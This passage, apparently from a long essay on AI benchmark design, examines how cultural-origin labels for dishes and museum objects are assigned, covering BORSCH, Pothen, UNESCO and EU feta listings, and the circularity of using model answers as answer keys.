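About 150 of the 433 parallel dishes (35%) have both Russia and Ukraine among their origins. Lavrouk and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models from 2024 on these dishes. The models named Russia more often than Ukraine when asked in Russian, and the reverse when asked in Ukrainian. This tendency was generally stronger in Russian, and it was stronger when the models were given a dish's name than when they were given photographs.

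If a dish's label is Russia and Ukraine, naming only one of them is incomplete but not false, and scores 0.50. The problem becomes visible only when someone compares the answers in Russian and Ukrainian, because the country named changes with the language of the question, while the dish's origin does not. A benchmark that stored only "Russia" for these dishes would make the models wrongly appear to know them well in Russian and badly in Ukrainian.

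*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) treats answers that vary with the language as a fault to correct through training. It uses questions from BLEnD with the country removed, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids?" The language of such a question is a reasonable clue to which country the person means, so different answers may be appropriate. The origin of chak-chak shouldn't change with the language, but training a model to answer consistently wouldn't solve the problem if it answered "Russia" in every language.

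Lavrouk and colleagues looked for the cause in mC4, a public collection of web text from 2019 often used to train multilingual models. For each dish, they took the documents that mention it along with any country, and calculated the share that include one of its labelled origins. Models did better on dishes that appeared in more documents with a correct country, but the share mattered more than the number. A dish that often appears alongside other countries is harder for models to match to a correct one, even if many documents mention the right country.

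The researchers then read 400 sentences in each language that mentioned a dish alongside a country not on its label. In Russian and Ukrainian, many of these pairings came from errors in extracting text from web pages, which were not a significant problem in English. Others came from words with two meanings or from places unrelated to the dish. Only some of the sentences gave a wrong origin.

Mixing Russian and Ukrainian names adds to the confusion. Russian names made up 41% of the mentions of these dishes in the Ukrainian text, and Ukrainian names made up 17% in the Russian text. Models answering in Ukrainian did worst on dishes whose Russian and Ukrainian names appeared about equally often in the Ukrainian text.

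This is good evidence that the training text affects which country a model names, though it is a correlation, and mC4 only approximates the models' training data. It is less direct evidence of why models favour the country of the prompt's language, because the researchers did not repeat the analysis on the dishes that Russia and Ukraine share. The analysis also depends on the labels. If the annotators overlooked a country, every document that mentions the dish with that country counts as misleading.

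Some mistakes don't involve shared dishes. Kivirma is a pastry from Gagauzia, a region of Moldova where many people speak Russian. When the researchers asked several popular models in Russian where it comes from, each named a different post-Soviet country, and none named Moldova.

### Confusion or a single label?

Many other studies that assign one country to each dish report high error rates. In *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026) tested whether models adapt dishes the way people do by having eight open models generate roughly 1.3 million recipes. They might ask for a traditional Jamaican version of couscous, for example. When people adapt a recipe for another country, they tend to change the text more when the two countries differ more in values, language, religion and location. On the measures where this pattern was strongest for people, it was mostly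 weak or reversed for the models.

The researchers checked which country the models put in the recipe titles. The attributions were wrong 25 to 50% of the time when the prompt didn't mention a country, and 15 to 40% of the time when it did. Most errors stayed within one region, such as naming Morocco instead of Tunisia, or China instead of Japan or Taiwan.

Shared dishes can't explain most of the errors in prompts that named a country. If someone asks for a Tunisian couscous and the model calls its recipe Moroccan, it hasn't done what the person asked, whether or not couscous belongs to both countries. The models evidently tend towards well-known cuisines even when the request is unambiguous.

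The 25 to 50% figure is harder to interpret, because an answer counted as "wrong" if it differed from the country in the dataset, GlobalFusion. *Crossing Boundaries* (2025), by the same researchers, describes how they built it. They collected recipes from English-language websites and assigned each one to the country in its title. If enough recipes paired a dish with a country, that pair became an entry in the dataset. Lasagne is therefore in GlobalFusion twice, as an Italian dish with 109 recipes and as a Mexican one with 257.

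If a prompt asks for a traditional lasagne without naming a country, a model always gives the same reply, because Carichon and colleagues switched off randomness. If the title includes "Italian", the reply matches one of the two lasagne entries and contradicts the other. If the check included both entries, no model could get both right, however much it knew about lasagne.

The dataset also treats "piroshki" as another spelling of "pierogi", though piroshki are usually stuffed buns and pierogi are dumplings. The researchers corrected the misattributions they found and acknowledge that others may remain. Their example of a misattribution is "Indian curry", which they describe as a British dish.

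Single labels cause similar problems with photographs. *World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) showed ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures of 247 foods from 30 countries. The models had to name each food and the country it is most closely associated with, and only one country counted as correct. When they chose the wrong country for a food photographed on its own, they tended to pick another on the same continent.

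Some of the benchmark's country labels are surprising. It labels rendang as Filipino, falafel as Egyptian and potato pancakes as Russian. It also labels char siu, a Cantonese roast pork, as Japanese, and karaage, a Japanese style of fried chicken, as Kenyan. A model that answers "Indonesia" for rendang or "Japan" for karaage is therefore marked wrong. Many other labels, such as Korea for bibimbap, are uncontroversial, so these examples don't show how much of the error rate comes from bad labels.

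*WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024), one source of the pictures, lists 2,414 dishes from Wikipedia and records both the cuisine each dish comes from and any others strongly associated with it. A benchmark that keeps only one country per dish loses this distinction.

Kim, Park and colleagues also ran a test that wrong labels can't affect, because it compares a model's answers with its own earlier ones. They showed the models the same food again, next to another food or in front of a street or landmark from elsewhere. On average, 15% of the answers changed to the country of the added food or background, and another 12% changed to a different country on the same continent. If a model stops identifying bibimbap as Korean because there is a Mexican street behind it, the change is a mistake. A change is easier to defend for rendang in front of a Malaysian street, since Malaysians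 also cook rendang and the background is a fair clue to whose version is in the picture.

*When Tom Eats Kimchi* found that models could recognise Azerbaijani dishes and still place them in other countries. A model might do this because it has learned too little about Azerbaijan, or because it has learned that people elsewhere eat the same dish. Dolma, for instance, is popular in Azerbaijan, Türkiye, Armenia and Iran, so "Türkiye" would be a reasonable answer to a question about which country people most associate with it. The researchers did deliberately choose pictures with little cultural overlap, so shared dishes probably account for only a minority of the errors. But someone who knows Azerbaijani food well may not know what people cook in Armenia, and could easily underestimate the overlap.

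The figures in BORSCH allow a rough estimate of how much error single labels cause. Suppose a model can name every country of origin of every dish, but the benchmark stores only one country per dish and accepts only one per answer. If 20 to 27% of the dishes have two origins, and the answer and the label are each picked from the two at random, they will differ for half of those dishes, and the model will get 10 to 13.5% of all questions wrong. If 35% of dishes have two origins, as at least 35% do in the parallel set, the figure is 17.5%. It would be higher if more countries shared each dish, and lower if the answers and the labels both tended to be the most famous country. Single labels could therefore account for a large part of a 25% error rate, but they are unlikely to explain most of a 50% error rate, or most of GPT-4o's errors on Azerbaijani food pictures, two thirds of which it got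 wrong.

To do better than an estimate, someone would have to check whether the country named in each wrong answer has a claim to the dish. Geographic distance can't replace that check. *CulTrace* (2025), a study of how models process culture internally, distinguishes "proximate" cultures, such as Japan when the target is South Korea, from "misattributed" ones, such as Japan when the target is Ethiopia. This is useful for measuring how far a model's answer is from the label, but it doesn't identify shared dishes. A model that calls bibimbap Japanese is wrong even though Japan is close to South Korea. If a dataset labeled karaage as Kenyan, the answer "Japan" would be far from the label but correct. Most errors in the recipe study fell within one region, but that doesn't show that those dishes were shared.

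Researchers could use Lavrouk and colleagues' labels for post-Soviet dishes to measure how many errors come from accepting only one country of origin. They could ask models to name a single country for each dish, then score the replies once against the full list of origins and once against one origin chosen at random from that list. To the extent that the annotators' lists are complete, the difference between the two error rates would be the share of replies marked wrong only because the answer key names one country.

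## Can museum records and official heritage lists settle the question?

The annotators of BORSCH had to search the web for the origin of each dish. For museum objects, a curator has usually done the research already, using the object itself and any papers that came with it. *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference labels from museum records. Its benchmark contains 750 objects, 328 from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 422 from the Getty in Los Angeles.

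The objects are ceramics, paintings, metalwork and sculpture from the Americas, Europe, the ancient Mediterranean and East Asia. There are 50 for each combination of type and region except East Asian sculpture, which had too few. A model receives only the image and fills in five fields of the museum's record in its own words: title, culture, period, origin and creator. An LLM judge then decides whether the answer for each field is compatible with the record. For example, the judge accepts "Japan" for "Japanese" and "Alsace, France" for an object from Strasbourg.

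The nine models that Jiang, Kabir and colleagues tested got between 36.16% and 49.82% of the fields right on average. They got all five fields right for only 2.13% to 7.87% of the objects. Eight of the models date from 2024 or 2025 and the ninth, GPT-5.4-mini, is small, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. Titles are part of the reason so few records are fully correct, because museums use terse names such as "Basin" and models add descriptions. Leaving out the title raises the share of fully correct records from 6% to 13% across all models.

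If a model's correct answers were scattered randomly across the objects, it would complete between 0.57% and 3.12% of the records, depending on the model. All nine models completed more than random scattering would produce, so each seems to have full information about a few objects and only fragments about the rest.

Culture was the easiest field for every model, with scores from 44% to 65%, but scores varied widely by region. GPT-4.1-mini named the recorded culture for 80% of the East Asian objects and 43% of those from the Americas. Without the images, when GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini received only the museum's name and the object's title, their scores for culture, period and origin fell by 12.6 to 32.2 points. Some titles, such as *Wakizashi*, a Japanese short sword, indicate the culture, but generic ones such as *Plate* don't.

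### When the record is blank

The benchmark records a culture for every object, but no period for 78, no origin for 114 and no creator for 126. An answer can't be checked against a blank field, so Jiang, Kabir and colleagues give a model the point only if it answers "unknown" or qualifies its answer with a word such as "possibly". They base this on the practice of cataloguers, who mark a hypothesis as tentative when they lack evidence.

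One object is a Chinese basin from 1825–1845 with no recorded origin. Under the rule, a model that answered "possibly Peru" would earn the point, but one that answered "China" would not. The basin's recorded culture makes China very likely, but the judge is instructed not to fill a gap from another field. The judge didn't always follow these instructions, and it accepted the definite answer "Jingdezhen", a Chinese porcelain town, as the basin's origin because the model had expressed uncertainty about the maker.

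Fewer than a tenth of the fields are blank, so the rule raises the overall average only from 42% to 44%. It affects creator scores much more, especially because another 201 objects list only an unknown maker. Answering "unknown" therefore earns the creator point for 44% of the collection. Without an image, GPT-4.1-mini declined to name a creator for about 97% of the objects, and its creator score rose from 36.4% to 43.7%. On objects whose creator the museum names, its score fell from 15.6% to 1.2%.

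A blank creator field may mean that nobody knows who made the object, that nobody has looked into it, or that a cataloguer left the field out. All 126 blanks are from the Met, whereas the Getty fills in the field in every record, using a phrase such as "unknown maker" when necessary. So at least some of the blanks probably reflect how the Met keeps its records rather than what its curators know.

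### A kappa for matching the record

The researchers chose a judge by comparing candidates with human decisions on a sample of 675 model outputs. Three people marked the sample, with two working independently on each output. Each pair's decisions on the culture field matched 94.59% of the time overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.892. The chosen judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, agreed with the final human decisions across all fields with a kappa of 0.787.

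The 0.892 is close to the 0.879 for BORSCH, but it measures something different. Pothen's annotators judged whether a model's answer matched the museum's record, without researching the object themselves. If a museum had wrongly catalogued a Korean bowl as Japanese and a model answered "Korean", both annotators would mark a mismatch. They would agree perfectly, but the model's correct answer would be scored as wrong.

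Jiang, Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that their three annotators, all co-authors, have no specialist background in the traditions concerned, so the annotators' decisions "measure agreement with the catalogue rather than cultural correctness". They also warn that museum records can contain uncertain attributions, gaps in an object's history and outdated terms. A culturally plausible answer may differ from the record, and an answer that matches it may repeat the museum's assumptions.

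This doesn't mean the records are mostly wrong. A curator who can turn a plate over and look for a maker's mark is better placed to label it than an annotator with a search engine. But the evidence for the labels comes from the curators' work, which the kappa doesn't measure.

### The American compote

Even in a correct record, the cataloguer has answered only the question they had in mind. One object in Pothen is a compote, a stemmed fruit dish, from the Union Porcelain Works, an American company. Qwen3-VL-Flash named the company correctly but gave the culture as Neoclassical European, the place of origin as France or Germany, and a date that was too early.

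The origin is wrong, and a model that can name the company should be able to name its country. The culture is less clear-cut. "European" is a reasonable answer for an American dish in a European style if "culture" means the tradition the design follows, but the answer is "American" if it means the maker's society. Pothen defines the field as the cultural affiliation in the catalogue, which leaves the choice to the museum, and for the American pieces the paper discusses, the cataloguers evidently went by the maker. A benchmark with separate questions about place and style would mark "European" wrong for the place and right for the style.

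The origin field is similarly ambiguous, because it can record either where an object was made or where it was found. For an Athenian cup found in a tomb in Italy, one museum could write "Greece" and another "Italy", and both would be correct.

Jiang, Kabir and colleagues conclude that models tend to follow what an object resembles rather than the record of its making. The compote supports this well, but their example of a butter pat, a small dish that the same company made in 1885, is weaker support. Two models placed it in France or Europe, one in Japan and one in China. If its style were plainly European, two of the four models got the style wrong too.

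### What an official list certifies

Governments and international bodies certify quite different things in their official statements about food, though a benchmark maker might take these statements for ready-made labels.

| Instrument | What it certifies | Is it exclusive? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, borscht (2022) | Cooking borscht matters to Ukrainians, and the practice urgently needs protection | No |
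| UNESCO, lavash (2014) | Making this bread is an expression of culture in Armenia | No |
| UNESCO, flatbreads (2016) | Five other countries have a culture of making and sharing flatbreads, including lavash | No |
| UNESCO, couscous (2020) | Four countries share the knowledge and practices of making and eating couscous | No |
| European Union, feta (2002) | Which cheese producers may sell under the name "feta" | Yes, for the name |

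UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, keeps lists of "intangible cultural heritage", which means practices and skills. In July 2022 it therefore listed the culture of cooking borscht in Ukraine rather than the soup itself. It used a fast-track procedure because people who had fled their homes in the war could no longer grow the vegetables or come together to cook. According to Michigan Public (2022), UNESCO said the listing recognises the social and cultural importance of borscht cooking among Ukrainians but "does not imply exclusivity, nor ownership".

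Many people understood it differently. The Times of Israel's *A dish served cold* reports that Russia vehemently opposed the listing. It also says the soup is common in Russia, in Poland and in Ashkenazi Jewish cooking, though nothing in UNESCO's statement denies this. *Ukrainian borscht is inscribed on the UNESCO List of Intangible Cultural Heritage*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Culture and Information Policy, quotes the minister as insisting that nobody has the right to take what is Ukraine's. SBS reports that a scientist in Kyiv called the decision a victory over Russia and said of borscht that "it's ours".

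These reactions are evidence of cultural association because they show that some Ukrainians claim borscht as their own and regard it as a national emblem. UNESCO's decision doesn't certify either point. A benchmark maker could cite the listing to support the statement that borscht is part of Ukrainian heritage, but not to mark "Russia" or "Poland" wrong. UNESCO's explanation also concerns a living practice rather than where people first made the soup.

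### Lavash, listed twice

Governments can treat such a list as a register of owners, as happened with lavash, a thin flatbread. In November 2014 UNESCO listed it as "an expression of culture in Armenia". Armenia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Lavash was inscribed on UNESCO Representative List of Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2014), counted it as the fourth "Armenian cultural value" on the list. Azerbaijan's culture ministry concluded nearly the opposite, according to Trend's *UNESCO clarifies inscription of lavash on Representative List of Intangible Heritage* (2014). It said that Armenia had originally proposed the title "Tradition of baking Armenian bread-lavash", and that the change of title showed that lavash doesn't belong to the Armenian nation and merely exists in Armenia too.

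The two governments disagreed about the wording of the title. "Armenian bread" can suggest that the bread is Armenian wherever people bake it, while "culture in Armenia" only places the practice there. A program that converts list entries into country labels would store "Armenia" for either title and lose this distinction.

Two years later UNESCO listed "Flatbread making and sharing culture: Lavash, Katyrma, Jupka, Yufka" for Azerbaijan, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Türkiye (Azerbaijan's National Commission for UNESCO, *Flatbread making and sharing culture*). Armenia then pressed for changes to the text of the decision. According to Armenpress' *Azerbaijan spreads disinformation on Armenian flatbread* (2016), the final version noted that the listing was not exclusive and that UNESCO had already listed lavash in 2014 as an element used in Armenia. The article also maintains that Armenian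 lavash differs from other countries' flatbreads in its preparation and significance. Yet an Armenian foreign ministry official quoted in *Armenia blocks Azerbaijan and Turkey's attempt to "usurp" lavash* (2016) described the bread as now part of the common heritage of several countries.

Nearly all of this comes from the two governments and from media on either side, so it is better evidence of what each side claimed than of what the committee intended. But the two entries alone show the problem for a benchmark. Someone who found only the 2014 entry would label lavash "Armenia", as the SCALE repository does, while someone who found only the later entry would list five countries and leave Armenia out. A model that answered "Armenia" would be marked right under the first label and wrong under the second.

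Couscous caused less trouble because the countries applied together. Algeria, Morocco, Tunisia and Mauritania submitted a joint entry despite major political differences, and UNESCO accepted it in December 2020, according to DW's *Couscous joins intangible heritage list* (2020). The four countries wrote in their nomination that people young and old, settled and nomadic, rural and urban, and of immigrant background "all identify with this element", as quoted in Africanews' *North Africa's iconic dish couscous gets UNESCO recognition* (2020).

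A joint entry is a better source for a label than a single country's entry, but it still lists only the countries that applied. Libyans eat couscous too, and Libya isn't among the four. DW calls couscous a Berber dish, but the Berbers, who live in several North African countries, have no state of their own to nominate it. A country's presence on the list is good evidence that its government regards the dish as part of its heritage, but a country may be missing only because it didn't apply.

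### Feta: exclusive, but only the name

A protected designation of origin is a much stronger instrument. It reserves a product name across the European Union for producers in a defined area who follow defined methods. The EU first registered "feta" for Greece in 1996. Denmark, Germany and France, which all made cheese under that name, challenged the registration, and the European Court of Justice annulled it in 1999 because the European Commission had paid too little attention to the situation outside Greece.

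The Commission then collected the kind of evidence that benchmark makers rarely have. It sent every member state a questionnaire about the production and consumption of feta and about what consumers understood by the word. The resulting regulation of 2002, which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes in its database of laws, sets out the answers:

- Greece made about 115,000 tonnes a year, almost all for its own market. Danish production had peaked at 110,932 tonnes in 1989, almost exclusively for export and from cow's milk, and had fallen to 27,640 tonnes by 1998.
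- Greeks ate 10.5 kg per person a year, Danes 0.7 kg and Germans 0.29 kg. Greece accounted for about 73% of all the feta eaten in the EU.
- Of 17 French-language reference works, 14 described feta simply as a Greek cheese.
- Most feta from outside Greece carried text or drawings that alluded to Greece.

The packaging is the strongest evidence, because companies that stood to gain from treating feta as a generic word were using references to Greece to sell it. A committee of experts concluded unanimously that consumers always associate the name with a Greek origin. The Commission registered the name again, and the court upheld its decision in 2005.

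The regulation is therefore good evidence that feta is an emblem of Greece, although most of that evidence is indirect. Dictionaries and labels show what lexicographers and marketing departments thought consumers believed. As with tea, the figures also depend on the method. According to the European Court of Justice's *Court of Justice Press Release (92/05)* (2005), more than 85% of consumption "per capita and per year" took place in Greece. That figure seems to come from adding up every country's consumption per head, so that Luxembourg counts as much as Germany. Greece's share by weight was 73%.

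The EU certified a narrower claim than "feta is Greek". The protected area covers mainland Greece and the department of Lesbos but excludes all the other islands, so cheesemakers in Crete can't call their cheese feta either. The decision also doesn't make white cheese in brine exclusively Greek. The court noted that people in various Balkan and southeastern Mediterranean countries have long made such cheeses under other names. The word "feta" itself comes from the Italian *fetta*, "slice".

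The benchmark question "Which country may sell cheese called feta in the EU?" therefore has a firm answer. But if the question is "Which culture does this belong to?" and the item is a photograph of white cheese, there is no firm answer, because the picture doesn't show whether the cheese was made in Greece or Bulgaria. Labeling it "Greece" treats an exclusive right to the name "feta" as a claim about a whole family of cheeses.

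### Communities as authorities

Museums write catalogues and governments nominate dishes for heritage lists, so both kinds of label can be assigned without involving the people whose culture they name. Jiang, Kabir and colleagues want future versions of Pothen to include descriptions written by the communities the objects came from.

The best-known statement of the case for this is the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. "Authority to control" bears most directly on reference labels, because it includes a say for Indigenous peoples in how data represents and identifies them and their knowledge. On this view, a museum that catalogues a mask under the wrong people, or under a name its own community rejects, has made a decision it had no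 authority to make, as well as an error.

This argument is about who has the right to decide, and it doesn't depend on communities always being right about history. A second argument is that people who still make or use a kind of object may know things about it that no document records, because many collectors never asked. They may recognise a family's pattern, know what a ceremony requires, or know that two objects in different museums belong together.

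Local Contexts, which Jane Anderson and Kim Christen founded in 2010, has turned these ideas into tags for digital records. Communities write and apply its labels. One kind of label names the people users should credit, while others explain, for example, that custom limits who may see the material or when in the year they may see it. Museums and researchers can't apply these labels for a community, but they can apply notices. An institution uses the Attribution Incomplete notice to state that the attribution in its record is incomplete, inaccurate or missing, and to open the record to correction.

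A benchmark maker could leave objects with an Attribution Incomplete notice out of the accuracy score until the community has responded, or at least report them separately. The notice marks an entry that the museum does not fully trust. Pothen distinguishes only between filled and blank fields, so if a museum has entered a culture, the judge marks a different answer wrong, however doubtful the entry is.

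Curators can reasonably reply that some questions need documentary evidence. A maker's mark, a dated invoice or an excavation report can establish a place and a date that no one remembers. The butter pat of 1885 has no obvious source community that could remember its making, and a factory's records would settle the matter better than a vote among Americans. Communities can also disagree with one another or have a stake in the answer. The dispute over lavash was between governments, but it shows how much a rival's claim can affect what people assert about their own traditions.

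How much a museum record proves about an item's culture depends on how the record was made. Suppose a museum bought a basket from a dealer in 1910 and recorded the culture the dealer named, but weavers from a neighbouring people now recognise the stitch as one their own families use. The record is good evidence of who sold the basket and when. It is only as reliable about who wove the basket as the dealer's knowledge, and the dealer may have had a reason to name the people whose baskets sold for more. The weavers' testimony is then stronger evidence, unless the people the dealer named used the same stitch. The record would deserve more weight if it included a note the collector made while watching the weaver at work.

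## Can associations that a model gives when prompted count as ground truth?

Language models have been trained on museum catalogues, heritage lists and cookbooks, so a benchmark maker could ask a model which culture a basket or a bread belongs to instead of searching archives. The answer is an elicited association, a link between an item and a culture that a model gives when prompted. Elicited associations cost almost nothing to collect, and a model will give one for nearly any item in nearly any language.

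The value of a model's answer depends on how people use it. Suppose someone asks a model where kimchi comes from and it answers "China". A researcher who studies the model can record the answer as a fact about the model. A benchmark maker can show it to annotators as a draft label to accept or correct, or store it as the reference label and mark other models against it.

A record of a model's answer can be accurate even if the answer is wrong. South Korea's intelligence service asked several chatbots about kimchi, according to The Korea Times' *DeepSeek claims kimchi's origin as 'Korea' in Korean, 'China' in Chinese* (2025). In Korean, the Chinese model DeepSeek called kimchi a signature Korean food. In Chinese it gave the origin as China, and in English it replied only that kimchi "is related to Korea". ChatGPT and CLOVA X, a Korean model, gave the same answers in every language. The agency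 was warning officials about DeepSeek at the time, and the results of a single set of questions may not be repeatable. But if the replies are as reported, they are facts about DeepSeek in early 2025 and have no bearing on where kimchi comes from. Anyone using DeepSeek's answer as a label would have had to choose a language first, and that choice would have determined the label.

### Draft labels and the people who check them

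The makers of SCALE had annotators check some of Gemini's suggestions, which assumes that people will catch a model's mistakes.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested that assumption in an experiment with 410 annotators. They used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, rather than cultural items. Five annotators marked each excerpt with themes such as "family and friends", and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. When annotators worked alone, the majority chose about 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. When other annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the effect.

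The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human labels. The average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. The suggestions may have drawn attention to themes that people had overlooked, and annotators who saw them failed no more attention checks than the others. But the rise of 0.32 can't reflect GPT-4's ability, because GPT-4 hadn't changed. Agreement between annotators also becomes less informative, because a shared suggestion raises kappa in the same way as a shared web source.

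The annotators were crowd workers with no particular connection to the conversations, and Schroeder and colleagues think experts might resist suggestions more. A Tatar cook who saw the suggestion "chak-chak: Russia" might well object, while an annotator who had never heard of chak-chak would have little reason to.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call annotators' uncritical acceptance of a model's suggestions the rubber-stamp effect. They recommend planting wrong labels among the suggestions and rewarding annotators who catch them. The share of planted errors that annotators miss gives an estimate of the share of real errors they miss. A benchmark maker could also have annotators name a culture before they see the model's answer, to record their independent judgment. Neither safeguard helps with items the model never suggested.

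### Why a model's answers make a circular answer key

If a benchmark uses Model A's answers as its labels, Model A scores 100%, no matter how many of those answers are wrong. Every other model's score is the share of items on which it agrees with Model A, so the benchmark measures similarity to Model A, not accuracy about culture.

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) argues against having a model label which documents answer a search query. No system can score higher than the answer key, so a model that writes the key limits the performance a test can measure. The same problem applies to cultural labels. If Model A writes the key and places the Gagauz pastry kivirma in Ukraine, a model that correctly answers "Moldova" loses a point, and it would lose more by learning other facts about Moldova that Model A gets wrong.

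In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues ran into a related problem when they scored search systems against documents picked at random from those the systems had found. This made the best systems look like the worst. Two other researchers later explained that most of the relevant documents in the pool had been found by many systems, so random picks rewarded systems for finding what the others found. The best systems did badly because they also found documents the others had missed.

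Dietz and colleagues measured how much circularity can distort scores. They took 60 search systems from a 2024 competition and used Umbrela, a program that has a language model grade how well each document answers a query. On the original systems, Umbrela's grades were a good substitute for human grades, ranking only about 8% of pairs of systems differently. The researchers then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's grades and used the same grades to score the re-sorted results. The share of pairs ranked differently from the human grades rose to 18%. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human grades.

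The re-sorting improved the search results even by the human labels, so Umbrela's grades contained real information about which documents were useful. But the grades were still unsuitable for measuring that improvement. The same could be true of associations from a model that contains a lot of information about food.

Taking the labels from a model that isn't being tested only works if the two models make unrelated mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option general-knowledge questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

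Suppose a benchmark uses Model A's answers as its labels, and A gets 80 of 100 items right. Model B gets 70 right (65 that A also got right and 5 that A got wrong). Both models are wrong on 15 items, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, B gains 9 points for wrong answers. Model C gets all 100 items right but scores only 80, because its answers differ from A's on the 20 items A got wrong.

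| Model | Items it gets right | Score against A's answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 |
| B | 70 | 65 + 9 = 74 |
| C | 100 | 80 |

The best model's score falls by 20 points and the weakest model's rises by 4. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as that model, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

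Their questions were not about culture, and models' errors about obscure items may be less alike. In Lavrouk and colleagues' test, each model placed kivirma in a different country, so a vote among models would at least have revealed a problem. A vote would not help with an error that most models share, such as a tendency to credit the best-known country in a region.

Human labels also impose a ceiling, as Soboroff accepts, and the best models of 2026 may answer questions about the world's food more accurately than five people from a recruitment platform. Their answers still need support from outside the model to count as ground truth. For questions of historical origin, a model can cite evidence, such as an excavation report, that people can check and that supports the label no matter which model found it. For emblems and community claims, what people think makes the answer true. A model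 may predict their views very accurately, but somebody has to ask them to check the prediction.

The circularity also arises only when the benchmark tests models. A museum that uses a model to sort 50,000 photographs by culture avoids it and only has to consider the model's error rate, which a curator can estimate by checking a sample. Using an LLM judge to compare replies with a label written by people isn't circular either, because the judge doesn't supply the correct answer.

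### MEMOED: tracing an association to its source

Li and colleagues treat the associations a model gives when prompted as facts about the model, and also try to explain where they come from. Their five-step method, MEMOED, requires a model whose training text can be searched, so they used OLMo-7B, a small model released in 2024, and Dolma, the text it was trained on.

1. The researchers gave OLMo-7B unfinished sentences for 110 cultures, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". A similar sentence asked what the neighbour was wearing. The model completed each sentence 100 times with "he", 100 times with "she" and 100 times with "my neighbor", which gave 300 completions per culture for food and 300 for clothing.
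2. A second model, Llama 3, picked out the items, which the paper calls symbols. There were 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different garments.
3. For each item and each culture that OLMo-7B had linked it to, the researchers looked for documents in Dolma that could have taught the model the link.
4. They calculated a contribution score, which is the number of those documents divided by the number of all documents that mention the item.
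5. They tested whether a culture's contribution score stood out from the scores of the other cultures linked to the same item.

A document passes the third step if it mentions the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, and the item and the culture appear within 2,048 tokens (word fragments) of each other, close enough for OLMo-7B to process them together. It also passes if it mentions the culture at least half as often as the others combined, and the item and the culture are no more than two sentences apart. A restaurant guide to Delhi that praises its biryani would count for India, while a list of rice dishes from forty countries would probably not count for any culture.

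To see how the score works, suppose 10,000 documents mention biryani and 2,000 of them pass the test for India. India's contribution score is then 0.2. The fifth step converts it into a z-score, which is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

z = (culture's score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

The mean and standard deviation cover all the cultures for which the model generated the item. The researchers classify the item as memorized for a culture if its z-score for that culture is at least 2.6. Z-scores are unstable when the model generated an item for five cultures or fewer, so in those cases the researchers choose the culture with the highest contribution score, if that score exceeds 1/110.

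Items and cultures that don't meet this standard can still be linked in other ways, so there are four kinds of association in all.

| Kind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | The training text ties the item distinctively to the culture | Kimono for Japan |
| Diffuse | The model gives the item for at least 55 of the 110 cultures, with no distinctive tie to any | T-shirt |
| Cross-culture generalization | The item is memorized for one culture, but the model gives it for another | Kimono for South Korea |
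| Weak association generalization | The item is a broader or vaguer version of a memorized or diffuse one | "Robe", from kimono |

About 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments were memorized for some culture, but those figures count each item once, however often the model produced it. In the completions, diffuse items made up 79% of the food and 91% of the clothing, while memorized items averaged 4% and less than 1%. A benchmark maker who stored OLMo-7B's most frequent answers would therefore collect many diffuse items, such as chicken and jeans.

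The share of memorized items also varied widely by culture, from 42% of the food completions for Mexico to none for Trinidad. The model had memorized no clothing for 65 of the 110 cultures. Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorized items (a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing). If MEMOED finds no memorized garment for a country, the most likely explanation is that Dolma contains little about that country's clothes.

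### What 257 annotators could confirm

To see whether memorized items are the ones people consider their own, Li and colleagues recruited 257 annotators from eight cultures: American, Chinese, Filipino, Ghanaian, Indian, Japanese, Mexican and Vietnamese. All were born in their culture and lived in the United States, so all but the Americans were emigrants. For each item, three annotators judged whether it originates from their culture or is emblematic of it.

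MEMOED's classifications matched the annotators' with a weighted F1 of 0.845 for clothing and 0.670 for food. A weighted F1 averages the scores for accepted and rejected items in proportion to the number of each, so it is hard to interpret without knowing those numbers. If annotators had rejected nine items in ten, a program that rejected everything would score 0.85. The lower figure for food at least shows that MEMOED's classifications of dishes often differed from the annotators'.

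Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question put to annotators. MEMOED classifies the business suit as memorized for Japan and the Western-style bridal gown as memorized for India. Neither item is an emblem of the country or comes from it. Li and colleagues see such cases as a strength, because the method finds commonly used items that annotators would overlook. But nobody asked the annotators about common use. Common use also wouldn't single out Japan, since people wear business suits to work in dozens of countries. Japan stands out here because documents about business suits are so often also about Japan.

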